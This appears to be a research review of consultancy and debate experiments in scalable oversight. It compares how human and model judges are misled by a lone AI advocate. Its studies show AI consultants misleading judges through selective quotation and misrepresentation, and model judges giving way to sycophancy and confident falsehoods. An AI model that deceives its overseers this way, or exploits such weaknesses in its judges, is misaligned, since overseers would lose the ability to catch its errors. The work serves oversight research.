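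Testing the objection requires knowing how accurate the models are without an advocate. The researchers appear to have measured this, since an appendix compares some of Qwen's results with a "zero-shot baseline", but they don't state the value in the text, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If GPT-4o without a persona could judge 60% of the claims correctly alone, the debates raised its accuracy by about 10 points, to 69.8%. If it could judge 80% correctly alone, the debates lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, and it matched people because it already knew many of the answers and the arguments didn't change them. For Qwen, if its accuracy alone was above 51.7%, the consultant made it worse. That seems likely, given that people reached 61.4% alone, but a small model may have known less than they did.

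In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's lead over people shrank after the consultant's argument, so the lead came from the model's prior knowledge.

A defender of model judges can reply that knowledge is a legitimate part of judging. Someone who wants a claim about vaccines checked has good reason to prefer the more accurate judge, wherever its accuracy comes from. This is a fair argument for using models to check well-documented facts, but a much weaker one for using them in scalable oversight, where the judge must assess answers it does not know. In the reading experiment, where the models had no prior knowledge to draw on, they did much worse with a consultant than people did.

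## The case that the set-up matters more than who judges

The third view is that consultancy studies disagree mainly because they give the judge different problems. If so, results should change a lot when the set-up changes, even if the judge stays the same. Two of the main studies, one with human judges and one with language models, show how much results change.

### The same people with two kinds of consultant

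Michael and colleagues worked with 19 people employed at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six members of the research team. The 19 served as both judges and consultants, and GPT-4 replaced the human consultant in some sessions. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, so they could improve.

| Consultant | Sessions | Followed correct | Followed incorrect | Discrimination | Accuracy |
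|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | 96 | About 88% | 40% | About 48 points | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 74% | 13% | 61 points | 80% |

The 88% is reconstructed by assuming that the human consultants were correct in half of their sessions. Both kinds of consultant had the same stories and rules, yet judges were three times as likely to follow an incorrect person as an incorrect GPT-4. Chance could explain the 6-point difference in accuracy but would rarely produce a 27-point gap in how often judges followed incorrect consultants.

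GPT-4 was a weaker advocate than people were. It quoted 169 new characters of the story per round, compared with 402 for people, and about a quarter of what it quoted repeated an earlier quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could often tell its answer was wrong by catching it in a clumsy lie or getting it to produce good evidence for the other side. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer, judges found no such clue and may have stayed doubtful, which would explain why they followed it less often than they followed people who defended the correct answer.

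Michael and colleagues blame the format for most of the errors. When a consultant misrepresents the story, no opponent can object or supply the missing passage, so the judge has to get the truth from the person who is hiding it. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence. Judges were right 10 percentage points less often in human consultancies than in human debates, even though they saw more of the story in the consultancies (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%).

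The format also affected how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. When judges reported less than 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with people. This fills a gap left by Khan and colleagues, who reported underconfidence only for debates.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023, then added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed during the study.

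Discrimination varies even more across other experiments with people. It was about zero among the Prolific participants who judged statements about science and technology, 21 points in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where judges already had beliefs about the subject, 56 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and 61 points with GPT-4 as consultant in 2023. This range is wider than the 48-point gap between people and models in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

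However, these experiments differed in their human judges as well as their set-ups. Some judges had months of practice with feedback, while others judged a single consultancy. A supporter of the third view could count training as part of the set-up, but that would make the view true almost by definition.

Khan and colleagues' experiment is a more direct problem for the third view, because its human and model judges faced the same questions with the same quotation tool and still differed by 48 points. A supporter can reply that the people had a week of practice and that a model had chosen the arguments, but nobody has shown that these advantages explain such a large gap. The third view therefore explains why studies disagree with one another more convincingly than it explains the gap within this study.

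### Model judges on nine kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues varied the questions much more widely, using 128 from each of nine tasks. Their four model judges ranged from Google's small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. The consultant was always Gemini Pro 1.5. For every question, it defended the correct answer in one consultancy and the incorrect answer in another.

| Type of task | Subjects | Hidden from the judge | Consultancy compared with judging unaided |
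|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (3 tasks) | Science-fiction stories, Wikipedia articles, graduate-level science with an expert's explanation | The source text | Not settled by the reported tests |
| Text only (5 tasks) | School mathematics, logic, exam questions, common misconceptions, graduate-level science | Nothing | Worse for two judges, unsettled for two |
| Images (1 task) | College-level questions with pictures | Nothing | Significantly worse for the one judge tested |

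Most of the tests that Kenton and colleagues describe compare debate with something else, so the entries in the last column need some explanation. On the reading tasks, debate beat both consultancy and unaided judging for three of the four judges, but we can't tell from this whether consultancy was better than unaided judging. It plausibly was, since Khan and colleagues' models did gain from a consultant on the same kind of story.

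On the text-only tasks, judges did better in debates than in consultancies. The weakest and strongest judges did even better when they answered alone, so consultancy must have been worse for them than no help. For the two judges in between, debate was either slightly better than answering alone or not significantly different from it, so consultancy could have been better or worse than answering alone.

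The clearest loss is on the image task, but that is only one task with one judge, Gemini Pro 1.5. The paper's main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than every other protocol on this task, while an appendix lists it as the one task without a clear difference between consultancy and debate. The appendix does not contradict the loss compared with unaided judging, but the inconsistency is a reason for some caution about the result.

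These losses show that hidden evidence cannot be the only reason consultants mislead judges. On the text-only and image tasks, the judge could see everything the consultant saw. The strongest judge was even the same model as the consultant, so it had no disadvantage in knowledge or skill. Kenton and colleagues regard that pairing as uninformative about scalable oversight, but it shows a model doing worse after listening to a copy of itself than when it answered directly.

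Under the break-even rule, a consultant can help a judge on one kind of task and hurt the same judge on another. If the judge follows correct consultants 30 percentage points more often than incorrect ones on every task, it scores 65% on all of them. That is better than the 50% it would get by guessing about a story it has not read, but worse than the 80% it might score alone on exam questions.

Real judges are probably not equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones on every task, and the types of task also differ in subject and difficulty. One pair of tasks comes close to isolating the effect of hidden information. Both use graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset, but in one the consultant also receives an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which the judge cannot see. However, the significance tests pool tasks by type, so they do not compare this pair separately.

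Some features of the set-up, such as the number of rounds, made no significant difference. If the third view is right, it is because of a few features, such as the judge's prior knowledge and what it can see.

Kenton and colleagues had no human judges, so their experiment cannot show whether people would lose accuracy on the same tasks. On the third view, they would. The results for people who judged claims about COVID-19 offer some support. They started at about 61% accuracy and gained nothing from the consultant, while the people in Khan and colleagues' study started at 60% and gained 18 points. But because the two groups started at similar accuracy, prior knowledge cannot explain the difference. Training, the lack of verified quotations and the influence of existing beliefs are more likely causes.

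### Letting the consultant choose its side

Open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side, is closer to how people use chatbots than assigned consultancy is. Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy without generating new arguments. They asked the consultant model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had defended the same answer. On the reading tasks, the model could read the source text before answering.

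The consultant chose the correct answer to 88% of questions on the reading tasks, 84% on the text-only tasks and 71% on the image task. Judges usually followed it and were about as convinced by its wrong answers as by its correct ones. They therefore scored highly on the questions it got right and poorly on those it got wrong.

In the first version of these results, a bug made the code use the judge model's own answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which consultancies to keep. In effect, the consultant defended whatever the weaker judge already believed. The researchers found the mistake after a reader pointed out that weak judges would apparently have scored higher by trusting the consultant. After the fix, weak judges' accuracy rose to roughly that of the consultant model answering alone, because the judges were passing on the consultant's answers, including its mistakes.

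In the corrected results, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in the matching form of debate on the reading tasks, and about equally accurate on the other tasks. They did slightly better in open consultancy than in debate when the consultant had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen a wrong one. The consultant is usually right, so a small gain on many questions can make up for a large loss on a few.

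Judges may also follow incorrect consultants more often in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, even though the arguments come from the same prompts. An incorrect consultant in assigned consultancy often has to defend an answer it would not have chosen, whereas in open consultancy it has chosen the wrong answer itself, and a judge with similar training may find that answer plausible too.

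### Accuracy when the consultant is usually right

The earlier formula for accuracy applies only when the consultant is right half the time. If it is right in a share *q* of cases, the judge is right when it follows a correct consultant or refuses an incorrect one:

accuracy = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)

The table compares the judge from the first invented example with one that always follows the consultant, using the error rates from Kenton and colleagues' three types of task:

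| Consultant correct | Judge with *c* = 90% and *f* = 80% | Judge that always follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 71% | 70% | 71% |
| 84% | 79% | 84% |
| 88% | 82% | 88% |

The first judge's accuracy rises from 55% to about 82%, although it gets no better at judging. When the advocate is right 88% of the time, the judge would score 6 points higher if it ignored the arguments and always agreed with the advocate.

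Judging beats blind following only when

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *c*) > *q* / (1 − *q*)

The left side is how many times more often the judge refuses an incorrect consultant than a correct one, and the right side is the odds that the consultant is correct. The judge in the example refuses 20% of incorrect consultants and 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 2, so it does better than blind following only if the consultant is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the consultant is right 88% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 7 for the judge to do better.

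Applying the formula to real judges can change which group looks best:

| Human judges and their consultant | *c* | *f* | Accuracy if correct 50% of the time | Accuracy if correct 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 80% | 76% |
| Stories, skilled people | 88% | 40% | 74% | 85% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 84% | 63% | 61% | 78% |

Of the three groups, the judges who faced GPT-4 about stories have the highest projected accuracy when the consultant is right half the time and the lowest when it is right 88% of the time. They refused correct consultants too often, which lowers accuracy more when most consultants are correct. At 88%, none of the groups would do as well as a judge who always followed the consultant. These projections hold fixed how often each group follows correct and incorrect consultants, but people who knew that a consultant was usually right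 would presumably follow it more often.

The same arithmetic could reverse the gap between people and models. Suppose the models in Khan and colleagues' experiment reached 54% accuracy by following every correct consultant and 92% of incorrect ones, while people reached 78% by following 85% and 29%. The accuracies are reported, but the splits are invented to match them. With a consultant that was right 88% of the time, the models would score 89% and the people 83%. The people's 24-point lead would become a 6-point lead for the models, although people would still be much better at detecting false arguments. Comparisons of human and model judges should therefore report how often each follows correct and incorrect consultants, because accuracy at one consultant error rate does not determine who would do better at another.

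### Whether assigned consultancy is a fair test

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong basis for comparing protocols. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models usually give true answers, OpenTrust would beat any protocol that relied on a weak judge's own assessment on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight. In a small check with school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

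Assigned consultancy avoids rewarding blind trust, but Sudhir and colleagues object that it makes debate look good too easily. A debate judge always hears the case for the correct answer, while half the time a judge in assigned consultancy hears only the case for the wrong one. They accept that confirming debate's advantage is worthwhile, but think the result helps little in choosing among other protocols.

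Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) the probability it gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. This measure does not depend on how often the AI chooses to be truthful. It closely resembles discrimination, but it subtracts the logarithms of probabilities instead of the rates at which the judge follows a truthful AI and a lying one.

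For their experiment, they used a version based on squared errors. By the formula they give, this equals twice the plain difference between the two probabilities, so it can be converted into the terms used for other studies:

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Equivalent discrimination | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points | 81% |
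| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points | 57% to 59% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points | 84% to 86% |

The last column assumes that the AI argues for each answer half the time. On these problems, the judge did far worse with the consultant than alone. The judge could see the whole problem, although some consultants had a calculator and the judge did not.

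A single argument had almost no effect, but a consultancy in which the judge could ask questions did great damage. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions from the AIs that gave a single argument, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut consultancies from three rounds to one. Sudhir and colleagues' experiment also used only 100 problems and one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

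The table also weakens part of the criticism. With an even split between right and wrong answers, accuracy depends only on discrimination, so both measures rank judges in the same order. This makes assigned consultancy a reasonable way to compare people with models, even if it is a weak baseline for debate. The objection to accuracy applies much more strongly to open consultancy, where a judge can score well by always believing the consultant.

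The main argument for keeping the even split is that training has to catch the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 880 are correct. A judge that always agrees is right 88% of the time, but it rewards the 120 wrong answers as much as the correct ones, so training does not favor correct answers. A judge that agrees with 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones is less accurate overall and fails to reward 88 correct answers. But it also withholds reward from 24 wrong ones, so training favors correct answers at least weakly.

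Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that noticing a stronger model's mistakes may be the judge's most important task. *When does debate help a weak judge* adds that accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the model to produce more bad work, while rejecting a right one mostly withholds a reward it deserved. That study used open consultancy on programming and logic problems. It scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not score well just by agreeing. On three of five pairs of models, debate scored about 14 to 16 points higher than consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. On the other two pairs, debate made almost no difference.

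The consultant's error rate may also change during training. A model that is right 88% of the time today has learned to be helpful and honest to some degree. If developers then reward it for convincing a judge who believes true and false arguments equally, that reward will not keep its error rate low. Sudhir and colleagues similarly point out that results from open consultancy depend heavily on how current models behave and may not apply to more capable ones.

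The right test therefore depends on what the judge is for. Someone who wants a correct answer from a chatbot that is right 88% of the time may do best by following it, unless they are unusually good at spotting its mistakes. A developer who trains the chatbot on that person's verdicts needs to know how often the person accepts a wrong answer. Overall accuracy in open consultancy can be high even when the person accepts many of the wrong answers.

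## Whether judges are misled by trust or by missing evidence

The three views first differ on why judges accept wrong answers, which error rates alone don't show. If people resist a lone advocate better than models do, people's mistakes should come mostly from missing evidence, while models should believe arguments too readily. If models judge as well as people, people should believe arguments just as readily as models do. If the set-up matters most, both should make mistakes because they lack evidence, and supplying it should help both.

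A judge can come to accept a false argument in several ways. It may tend to agree with whoever is addressing it, which researchers call sycophancy in language models. If so, the same argument should work better coming from the judge's conversation partner than from a third party. It may respond to style, such as a confident tone, in which case changing the tone should change the verdict even if the speaker and the facts stay the same. Or it may reason sensibly from the evidence the consultant selected. In that case, showing the judge what the consultant left out should have a large effect on the verdict, while changing the speaker or tone should have little.

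### Why people chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts that people gave in their main test. For each one they read the transcript, the judge's written explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then noted every cause that had contributed. People were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so roughly 100 of the 161 verdicts came from consultancies. One verdict can have several causes:

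| Cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of an incorrect consultant | 74% | Does not apply |
| Judge went along with an incorrect consultant despite no plausible evidence | 14% | None listed |
| Correct advocate chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread the exchange or overlooked key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |

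In the typical failure, the consultant quoted sentences that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. The judge asked for contrary evidence and often got none. An honest consultant also has none to offer when the story contains none, so the judge cannot tell from the lack of contrary evidence whether the consultant is honest.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead a sensible judge. Suppose the judge always asks for any passage that counts against the consultant's answer. Correct consultants have no such passage to report, while incorrect ones inadvertently reveal one 40% of the time and otherwise claim that there isn't one. Out of 100 correct and 100 incorrect consultants, 160 report nothing, and 100 of those are correct. The judge's best policy is to believe all 160, which gives it an overall accuracy of 70%. It still follows 60% of incorrect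 consultants, even though it isn't gullible. If incorrect consultants never revealed such a passage, asking would not help, and the judge's accuracy would be 50%.

A sensible judge would be only about 62% sure after hearing nothing, so a judge's confidence helps to distinguish sensible inference from misplaced trust. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people facing human consultants were overconfident, which suggests that they allowed too little for what the consultant might be hiding.

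The 74% and 14% may also understate how trusting people were. Khan and colleagues counted a judge as too trusting only if the consultant had offered no plausible evidence. A judge who put far too much faith in one weak but relevant quotation would not count as too trusting, and would probably be counted as having failed to get the key evidence. In static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, so the human judge had no chance to get evidence out of the consultant.

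The analysis also covers only wrong verdicts. People may not have seen the key passages in many of the consultancies they judged correctly. To show that missing evidence caused the mistakes, the researchers would need to know how often judges lacked it when they correctly rejected an incorrect consultant's answer.

### When people can look for the evidence themselves

If judges were misled only by missing evidence, they should correct the AI's mistakes once they can do their own research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

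This was open consultancy. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They earned $17.50 per question, and the 39 people in the second wave could earn another $15 for nearly every correct answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. Half the participants also received research questions GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer, and this group scored 73%. They moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones.

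Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. For instance, a translation into Lojban might rest on five correct word meanings and one wrong one. Someone who looks up only the five correct meanings will feel reassured without having checked the wrong one.

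Another possible explanation is that searching the web for answers to these hard questions might push people towards the same wrong answers whether or not they had read GPT-4's. Ten people who searched the web without any AI help scored 73%, but the main results give only their overall accuracy. To show bias, we would need to know how they did on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, although with so few people this is only suggestive.

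In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. Of the 192 questions the model had answered wrongly, people got 72 right. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the correct answer. So when people avoided a wrong answer, it was usually because the conversation had given them better evidence.

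The half of these participants who had first read arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This also suggests that missing evidence misleads judges, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

### Convincing explanations that were wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared AI explanations with the underlying evidence. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims that other crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, another saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and another saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. ChatGPT reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

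| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The explanations saved people time and improved overall accuracy as much as the passages did. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation were 14 points less accurate than people with no help. With 16 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so its size is uncertain. Even the passages raised accuracy on these claims to only 54%, so ChatGPT tended to fail where the evidence was hard to interpret.

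When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided, two reasons came up most often. Some people knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT. Others found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. This second reason is harder to classify as trust or missing evidence, because a quotation is evidence, and relying on it is reasonable until there is cause to doubt it.

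Another group saw both the explanation and the passages. They relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw the explanation alone, which suggests some of the misplaced trust came from having nothing to check the explanation against. They were no more accurate overall than people who saw only the passages.

These results and the COVID-19 experiment produced strikingly similar following rates:

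| Task | Ended on the AI's side when it was right | Ended on its side when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o assigned a side | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Wikipedia claims (Si and colleagues) | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues, 192 people) | About 82% | About 63% | About 20 points |

The last row is an estimate based on the overall accuracy and the 72 correct answers, and it counts anyone who ended undecided on a wrong answer as having followed it. The three figures are close partly by luck, since the people who faced Claude Opus 4.5 could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But people without training followed a wrong AI nearly two-thirds of the time on three quite different tasks. This makes it hard to argue that people in general are wary of a lone advocate, as the trained judges in the reading experiment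 were.

### Quotations that model judges should have doubted

Khan and colleagues sorted the human judges' mistakes by cause but did not do the same for the model judges. They did look for biases in the model judges, including one they call sycophancy, where the judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to trust them.

Khan and colleagues demonstrated this by altering debate transcripts on 150 questions. In some versions they removed the tags around the quotations, and in others they changed one side's tags from verified to unverified without changing the words. A judge that follows its instructions should turn against the side whose quotations have lost their verification. With the early instructions, the model's accuracy barely changed. After they explained the tags more fully and told the judge to consider them while reasoning, its accuracy rose when the incorrect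 side lost its verification and fell when the correct side did.

Both sides argued in these transcripts, so the judge could not have been agreeing with whoever was speaking. Its failure to discount doubtful evidence would be better called credulity than sycophancy. Better instructions largely fixed this failure, and GPT-4-Turbo mostly used genuine quotations when it argued in debates. So fake quotations are unlikely to explain why model judges later scored only 54% in consultancies.

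In a second test, GPT-4-Turbo acted as both advocate and judge, and the advocate could present only quotations, only arguments in its own words, or both. In both consultancy and debate, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The paper describes the advantage of quotations alone over the usual mix of both as large, but shows the scores only in a chart.

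The low score for arguments alone is easy to explain, since a consultant defending a wrong answer can lie more freely when it doesn't have to quote. The high score for quotations alone is more informative because the consultant still chose what the judge saw. Selective evidence misled the model less by itself than with commentary, so the commentary must have caused some of the errors.

Removing the consultant's commentary takes away false interpretations along with any persuasive style, so the result doesn't show that the judge fell for a confident tone. A correct consultant may be able to quote a sentence that settles the question, but an incorrect one often needs commentary to explain how a sentence supports its answer. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have had to keep the interpretation and rewrite it in a flatter tone.

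The experiments came closer to testing style when they varied the length of arguments. Before GPT-4-Turbo, advocates that wrote longer arguments won more debates, so the main experiments had strict word limits. In a pilot, people also judged arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words. Their accuracy in debates stayed high throughout the pilots, but both debaters had the same limit, so this doesn't show whether people found longer arguments more persuasive. Some model judges, most of all GPT-3.5-Turbo, also changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people, though it sometimes remained over 98% confident when it reversed its verdict. Mistakes of this kind have nothing to do with persuasion, but they still count in a consultancy score.

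### Models that give way to a speaker

Better evidence that models agree with a speaker regardless of the speaker's arguments comes from experiments in which someone disputes an answer the model has just given. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* defines sycophancy as abandoning a correct answer because of the pushback itself, rather than any new evidence in it. In the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023), which *Jagged Judges* (2026) summarizes, accuracy dropped by 5–25% after the single challenge "Are you sure?", which contains no argument or evidence. A model might still take the question as a hint that it had made a mistake.

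*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) presented counterarguments to models in two ways. In one, the model answered a question and a user then disagreed. In the other, the model saw both positions at once and judged between them. Models were more likely to endorse the counterargument when it came as a user's follow-up. This is close to the ideal test for agreement with the speaker, because the model's relationship to the argument changes while the case for it stays the same.

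They also found that detailed reasoning made a user's rebuttal more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casually worded feedback swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when it came with no justification. If the models were simply deferring to an authoritative tone, the formal critiques should have worked better.

A consultancy judge is in a somewhat different position. It usually has no earlier answer to defend, and its task is to assess what the consultant says rather than to help the consultant as it would a user. Kim and Khashabi therefore show that models have the tendency, but not how much of it remains when a model acts as a judge.

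The tendency is also hard to measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way to scripted objections. The benchmark's two kinds of objection differ both in when they arrive and in whether they name an answer for the model to adopt, so either could explain a difference in results. The audit also separates changes towards the correct answer from changes away from it. This matters just as much in consultancy, where a judge that gives way equally often in both directions is not distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

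### When a forceful falsehood beats a plain truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) studied confident assertion using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral terms, and another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting doubt. A third copy read both and chose. They tested five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

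Their persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. A second version of the measure gives more weight to confident mistakes:

confidence-weighted rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 30 of 100 questions, for a plain override rate of 30%. If its confidence averages 0.9 on those 30 questions and 0.6 on the other 70, the confidence-weighted rate is 27 / (27 + 42), or 39%. The weighted rate is higher because the judge was more confident, on average, when it was wrong.

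All five models sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little information, while longer ones let the false side use more rhetoric.

The override rate is weaker evidence about consultancy than its name suggests. The judge heard two speakers, as in a debate, so a general tendency to agree could not have determined which one it chose. The false answer always had the forceful style and the true answer the neutral one, so the effect of style can't be separated from the appeal of the falsehood. A small model already inclined towards a common myth would have picked it even if the advocate had put it plainly, and the override rate would still have included that choice as persuasion. Giving the true answer the forceful style in half of the cases would have separated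 the two effects.

### Model judges with no one to mislead them

Missing evidence can mislead a model judge even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had model judges check other models' output, with or without the source material that the output should have followed. In one case, an assistant had retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge given only this answer flagged no problems in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them included a price range.

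The researchers scored judges on a set of claims with known labels by averaging the share of faulty claims they flagged and the share of sound claims they let pass, which is how accuracy is calculated in an evenly split consultancy. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The worst score with the source was nearly 19 points above the best score without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

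When the judges saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to what they were checking, they found 98% as many errors as when they saw all of it. A short excerpt can therefore be enough if someone chooses it fairly. A consultant also shows the judge a small part of the source, but a consultant arguing for a wrong answer has an incentive to leave out the most relevant part.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho did not include an advocate, so their result shows how much a model judge depends on the source, but not whether the judge would use the source to resist a persuasive argument that contradicts it.

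### Whether people and models took the same tests

The studies mostly used different tests for the two kinds of judge, which makes the contrast between deceived people and sycophantic models less secure than it appears:

| Test | What it can reveal | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same counterargument, as a follow-up or side by side | Agreement with the speaker | Not tested | More agreement with a follow-up (Kim and Khashabi) |
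| Different wording or length | Reliance on style | Length varied in a pilot (Khan and colleagues), wording not tested | Casual wording persuades more (Kim and Khashabi), as do longer arguments (Khan and colleagues) |
| Quotations without commentary | Effect of the advocate's own words | Not tested | More accurate (Khan and colleagues) |
| Access to source material | Effect of missing evidence | Less reliance on wrong explanations (Si and colleagues), but more confidence in wrong answers after web research (Recchia and colleagues) | Much more accurate, with no advocate present (Kumar and colleagues) |
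| Causes of each wrong verdict | All of these, roughly | Mostly missing evidence (Khan and colleagues) | Not examined |

Only argument length and access to source material were varied for both human and model judges, and the tests of these two factors also differed. People, like models, might well back down when asked "Are you sure?", and a closer look at model judges' wrong verdicts might show that most were made without the key evidence.

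In the reading experiment, people and models faced the same questions and used the same quotation tool, so about the same evidence was missing for both. Missing evidence can explain why people scored below 100%, but not why the models scored 24 points lower than people. That difference must come from how the judges weighed what they saw. The models may have trusted the consultant too much, or they may have reasoned less well about the evidence. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts as people in the calibration test, so sorting its wrong verdicts by cause would show how often it believed a consultant that had offered no plausible evidence.

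## Whether more capable judges do better

If GPT-4-Turbo did badly in consultancies because it reasoned poorly about the evidence, more capable judges should do better. Khan and colleagues tested this on their larger set of 400 questions by giving several model judges the same transcripts. Stronger judges did better unaided and with the full story, and were clearly more accurate in debates, but they were hardly more accurate in consultancies.

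The design may have hidden some of the benefit of having a more capable judge. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in every consultancy, so a stronger judge could not ask better ones. GPT-4-Turbo had also chosen the consultant's arguments. Since it was the strongest judge, this would lower the top score in consultancy and flatten the trend.

A model seems to judge debates more accurately when it also chooses the debaters' arguments. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell when Khan and colleagues used a different model to choose them. The selection method may therefore have exaggerated the contrast between debate and a lone advocate.

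### How much of the gap a consultant closes

Khan and colleagues also compared judges by performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between a judge's unaided accuracy and its full-text accuracy that a protocol closes:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the full text − unaided accuracy)

In the main test, model judges scored 48% unaided, 76% in debates and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore recovered 28 of the 44.5 points between the unaided and full-text scores, or 63% of the gap, while consultancy recovered about 13%. On the 400 questions, stronger judges recovered more of the gap in debates and less in consultancies.

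It would be easy to conclude that consultants misled the stronger judges more, but the formula can give this result even when accuracy rises slightly. Here are two invented judges:

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Full text | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 56% | 75% | 6 / 25 = 24% |
| Stronger | 54% | 57% | 92% | 3 / 38 = 8% |

The stronger judge is one percentage point more accurate in consultancy than the weaker judge, but it recovers only a third as much of the gap between its unaided and full-text accuracy. Its unaided accuracy is higher, which leaves less for the consultant to add. It also makes better use of the full text, which widens the gap. The rise in the full-text score from 75% to 92% would, on its own, have reduced the share recovered from 24% to 14%.

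In Khan and colleagues' experiment, more capable judges did better on both baselines but were only about as accurate as weaker judges in consultancy, where the judge hears a lone advocate. This does not necessarily mean that the stronger judges were easier to fool.

### When the judge knows more

Kenton and colleagues found that their four judges ranked roughly in order of general capability. Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best. On the reading tasks, stronger judges tended to be more accurate in every protocol, including consultancy.

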